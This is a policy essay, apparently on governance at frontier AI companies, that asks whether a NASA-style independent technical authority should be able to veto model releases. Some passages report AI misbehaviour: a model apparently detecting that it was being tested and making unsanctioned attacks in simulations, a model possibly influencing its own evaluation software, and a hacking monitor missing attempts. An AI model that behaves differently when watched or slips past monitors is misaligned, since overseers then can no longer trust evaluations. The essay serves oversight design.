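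In *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Akash suggested giving a veto to the chair of the advisory group and the head of the Preparedness team. A commenter replied that a company might fill a job differently once it came with a veto, and that it is better to have someone who notices problems but must persuade others than someone with a veto who doesn't notice them. NASA has a similar problem with appointments, since a program manager must agree to the choice of the program's chief engineer. A company can also abolish the job, as OpenAI did when it dissolved its Preparedness team in 2026, which could have ended any veto held by the team's head.

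The closest published proposal to NASA's arrangement is in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026). "Normalization of deviance" is sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how people come to accept a departure from safety norms because nothing has gone wrong yet. Barkett and colleagues would separate the authority to halt a release from the authority to ship it, and would prevent managers under pressure to ship from overruling a halt. Staff would put objections in writing, get written answers, and appeal through a separate chain. The paper's cases are Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It does not discuss the technical authority NASA built after Columbia, or specify who, if anyone, could overrule a halt.

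*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 forum post, proposes an independent body that could stop a company from moving to a more capable model until it had met set criteria. The post oversimplifies Apollo's history by presenting it as a program that skipped no steps. NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon before any crew had tested the lunar lander in Earth orbit, partly because the lander was late.

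The published comparison is therefore thin. None of these writers sets out the full case for giving an AI company a technical authority like NASA's, but it can be reconstructed from five premises:

1. AI companies decide on releases under competitive deadlines.
2. The people who judge a model's safety depend on the people who want to ship it.
3. Separating them leads to better decisions.
4. AI has technical requirements that a separate authority could own.
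5. Someone above both sides can judge fairly between them.

### Deadlines and a rival's release

There is good evidence that AI companies face competitive deadlines. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Jackson (2026) wrote in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that users promised to switch to Anthropic's models when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its developer conference.

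If an AI company holds a model back, a rival may release one that is just as dangerous, and the public may be no safer. NASA does not have this problem, because nobody flies in a capsule while NASA holds it back to fix a valve.

A delay helps less the more the two models' risks overlap. Suppose either model, released alone, would create a 1-in-100 chance of a major cyberattack. If the same criminals would use whichever model they could get, the second release would add almost nothing to that chance. If the models helped different criminals carry out different attacks, the second release would raise it to almost 2 in 100. Estimating the overlap is technical work, so a technical authority should do it rather than the executive who wants to launch. But the authority may be unable to test the rival's model before the rival launches it, in which case it would have to guess.

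Companies could avoid the problem by slowing down together. In *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported that chief executives of leading companies were calling for a slowdown. Benton warned that companies agreeing to one would currently risk antitrust liability. An internal authority can't remove that legal risk.

### Salaries, shares and dismissal

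An AI company could pay its safety staff from a separate budget, as NASA does, and they could still have a large financial stake in a release, because many of them own shares. If an engineer holds $3 million in company stock and expects that refusing a release would lower the price by 4 percent, the engineer would expect to lose $120,000 by refusing.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, two months before his shares vested. Antonin (2026) quotes him in *Good people refuse to do bad things* as saying that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. Few people would make that sacrifice, and a company should not need its safety staff to make it.

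Shares can also encourage caution, since a disaster could make them worthless. But a shareholder can lose only the value of the shares, however many people the disaster hurts. A company could pay the members of its technical authority entirely in cash and require them to sell any stock they already own. Frontier companies pay technical staff extremely well, as *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* notes, so the cash salaries would have to be high to attract equally good people.

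Safety staff also depend on the company for their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They had just lost their jobs, and their account doesn't settle whether OpenAI had good reason to dismiss them. But it suggests that a safety authority needs protection from dismissal as well as a separate budget. An authority is not very independent if the chief executive can fire its members at will, so the board should have to approve any dismissal.

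### Does separation lead to better decisions?

Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that disasters can't show how often such pressures end in failure. A fair test would also need organizations whose safety staff reported to production managers and that had no accident.

They also admit that companies that frequently revise their AI safety policies may be drifting toward failure or may be learning under difficult conditions. To tell the difference, they suggest checking whether revisions follow new safety findings or competitors' moves. By that test, Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally looks like drift, because the company cited what other developers would do. OpenAI's tighter controls after the Hugging Face breach look more like learning, but two cases are far too few to show which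 explanation is right.

Separation could also leave the authority without the knowledge it needs. Barkett and colleagues write that the expertise needed to evaluate frontier models accumulates where people build them. This is a reason to put the authority inside the company and give it full access to the models and enough computing power to repeat the tests. A checker without its own staff may also have to rely on the company it is checking. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on behalf of the company's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

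Separating people may not be enough if both groups rely on the same AI model. The Apollo post reports that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software for evaluating that same model. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it. NASA's principle that people should not grade their own work would have to cover models too, so the authority would need to check its testing software by hand or with a different model.

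### Requirements that nobody has settled

In the hypothetical valve case, NASA's engineers could refuse a waiver by pointing to a standard of 400 cycles. AI has few comparable standards. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists potentially ambiguous safety goals and the "black box" nature of the models among the difficulties of regulating AI like nuclear power. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, which opposes government approval of models, raises the questions of what safety means, who defines it, and how long it takes to prove.

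This is a serious objection, but companies do have some requirements. Many publish thresholds for dangerous abilities. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* describes these thresholds as one of the few mechanisms that might lead a company to refuse a release. An authority could own them and decide when a model has crossed one.

The technical authority could also control the standard of evidence. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends that reviewers of a company's safety case also read a "risk case" arguing the opposite, which outside experts could write. It also recommends deciding how to assess these cases and, ideally, agreeing on what evidence is sufficient. A company that wanted to release a model on weaker evidence would then need a waiver, even if nobody could state in advance exactly what a safe model does.

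Some of that standard can be numerical. If a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, evaluators can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 times, they need about 30,000 tests without a failure. The authority could set the number of tests and refuse to let the company stop early.

However, the calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Jackson described a report by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations and often appeared to detect that it was in one. If a model can detect a test, running more of the same tests adds much less information than the calculation implies. An authority that owned this requirement would sometimes have to say that no available test was good enough.

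### An appeal to the chief executive

NASA's Administrator wants to meet launch dates but has no financial stake in the missions. An AI company's chief executive has investors to satisfy and may hold a lot of stock. If the chief executive hears the final appeal, a fair decision is therefore less likely than at NASA, where it is already uncertain. The company's board could hear appeals instead, but directors also answer to investors unless the company has given some of them a different duty, as OpenAI has done with its safety committee.

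At NASA, a spacecraft's crew or their representatives must consent to the risk before a flight, and the Administrator consents for the general public. If an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims will mostly be people who never used the model, and nobody elected the company's chief executive to accept that risk for them. A better-designed chain of command inside the company would not give the chief executive that authority.

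Jackson therefore argues that governments should assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for a mandatory, independent review before any frontier model is released in the United States. It also warns that politicized decisions could let more dangerous models onto the market. *An FDA for AI* adds that the harm from a delay includes deaths that faster diagnosis might have prevented, and that requiring a government license for a tool that generates speech could be unconstitutional.

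These are good reasons to limit the scope and length of a regulator's review, but they do not make the chief executive a better judge of what the public should risk.

### More than one launch day

A shuttle launch was a single, clear event, but the danger from an AI model can begin before any public release, as the Hugging Face breach showed. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two AI research fellows, said companies had many times not deployed safeguards internally.

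A company could require the technical authority's agreement before a major training run continues, again before staff use the model widely, and again before customers get it. Repeated reviews take more work, but an early refusal is easier to accept because nobody has announced a release date. In 2006, by contrast, NASA's chief engineer voted against launching a shuttle that was already on the pad.

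The last check should be stricter when the company can't reverse the release. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can withdraw the model when a problem appears, although it can't undo an attack that has already happened. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explained that users of such a model can delete the code that enforces safety conditions or train the model to ignore them. Publishing weights is more like a launch, and nobody should be able to do it while a safety objection is unresolved. For a hosted model, a limited release with a tested way to shut it down may be a reasonable compromise.

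### One release under three designs

Suppose a company plans to release a hosted AI agent in six days, one day before a rival launches something similar. The company's standard requires a monitor to catch 95 percent of attempts to use the agent for hacking. In a test with 1,000 attempts, the monitor catches 910, a shortfall too large to be due to chance. Engineers need four weeks to fix the monitor. The head of product wants to launch on time and argues that the test was harder than anything real users will try.

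If criminals made 10,000 attempts in those four weeks, about 900 would get past the monitor. If the company waited, none would get through on the company's model, though some criminals would switch to the rival's model.

Under the Columbia board's design, a separate technical authority owns the 95 percent standard, and only it can waive the standard. The authority repeats the test, finds that the attempts were realistic, and refuses to grant a waiver. The head of product then goes to the chief executive. The Columbia board never specified what happens next, so the chief executive could claim the right to overrule the authority, lower the standard to 90 percent, or replace the authority's head. The authority may also take more than six days to repeat the test, in which case the company will argue over whether to launch without its answer.

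Under the warrant system, one named engineer makes the decision, with authority that comes from the company's chief engineer. The warrant holder asks trusted agents to check the test, but they work on the company's products and have their own deadlines. If the warrant holder refuses, the head of product can appeal to headquarters. If the warrant holder approves, the chief engineer can still decline to sign the release certificate. Having to approve the waiver by name should make the warrant holder careful, but everyone would also know whom to pressure. A company that releases several models a month could also give a few people more requests than they can examine.

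Under the 2006 rules, the waiver request goes to a technical authority within the company's engineering organization, which knows the monitor best. If the authority refuses, the dispute goes to the head of product's superior and the engineering director. If both think 91 percent is enough, they can grant the waiver without the chief executive hearing of it, although the engineer can keep dissenting. The engineering director may be tempted to agree if many of the department's jobs depend on the product. The safety organization must separately accept the remaining risk, so the objection could still succeed there.

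Another weakness of the 2006 rules for AI is that a head of product could argue that a hosted model is easy to withdraw, and use the right to "proceed at risk" to give it to a few thousand customers before anyone hears the appeal. To prevent this, the company would need to state that no customer may have the model while a required agreement is missing.

| Design | Who decides first | Who can overrule a refusal | Likeliest failure |
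|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia board's | Separate technical authority | Not specified; probably the chief executive | The chief executive changes the standard |
| Warrant system | One named engineer | Chief engineer, then chief executive | Too many requests for too few people |
| 2006 rules | Engineering organization | Engineering and product leaders together, then chief executive | Leaders settle it quietly in favor of launching |

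In all three designs, the company could still launch before its rival. Making a refusal binding for a short time could prevent that. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that any worried staff member in a government-backed AI project could trigger an initial halt, while longer pauses would need more senior approval. A company could adapt this by letting its technical authority block a release for 14 days, after which the chief executive could overrule it.

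The rival would then launch before the chief executive could decide. The company would lose its chance to be first, but it could test the rival's model and estimate how much danger its own would add. Some pressure to release would remain, since customers might already be leaving. An authority could also stop a release indefinitely by repeating the 14-day block, so it should get only one block for each problem.

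### Leaving or staying

Some critics think no arrangement inside a company can be enough. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit. He wrote that their work was not slowing the race enough because it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of "making the next model easier to ship." In his view, shareholders, profit and the race constrain the chief executives. That constraint is also an objection to giving them the final appeal.

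Bengio's letter is partly a recruitment pitch, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI, and told readers it needed people like them. He also conceded there were "real reasons to continue," especially the information and resources that company staff have and the public lacks.

People who stay can also argue that if the most worried employees leave, the rest will be less likely to object. Benton described colleagues who fear that less conscientious people would replace them. This reasoning is dangerous because it can justify staying in almost any job. Coxon, whom Bengio quotes, saw an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who accepted the race and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

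Staff can also speak out without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. He stayed, writing that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence. Korbak and colleagues reported that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for pacing the frontier of AI development. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that researchers were leading a revolt from inside both companies. The later dismissals at OpenAI suggest that this influence may last only as long as management tolerates it.

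A technical authority would strengthen the case for staying at the company. Bengio's criticism applies most clearly to people who make models easier to release but can't refuse a release. If the company needed their agreement, they could stop a dangerous launch. The authority would also need the people Bengio wants to leave, because it would have to find a model's problems to know when to use its veto.

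Benton chose a third course and left Anthropic to join METR, where he hoped to show that independent checks are possible. Others want checks with legal force. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reported on an open letter that asked for such a regulator and for AI breaches to be made public. Bengio himself does not expect enough regulation in time.

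Outside authority can also fail. According to Barkett and colleagues, FAA managers overruled their own engineers' concerns about certifying the 737 MAX. An AI regulator would also depend on companies for much of its information, as NASA did with Boeing's Starliner. The regulator would be in a stronger position if each company had a technical authority and had to report each of that authority's refusals to the regulator before releasing the model. The chief executive could still disagree with the engineers, but the regulator would know about the disagreement in time to act.
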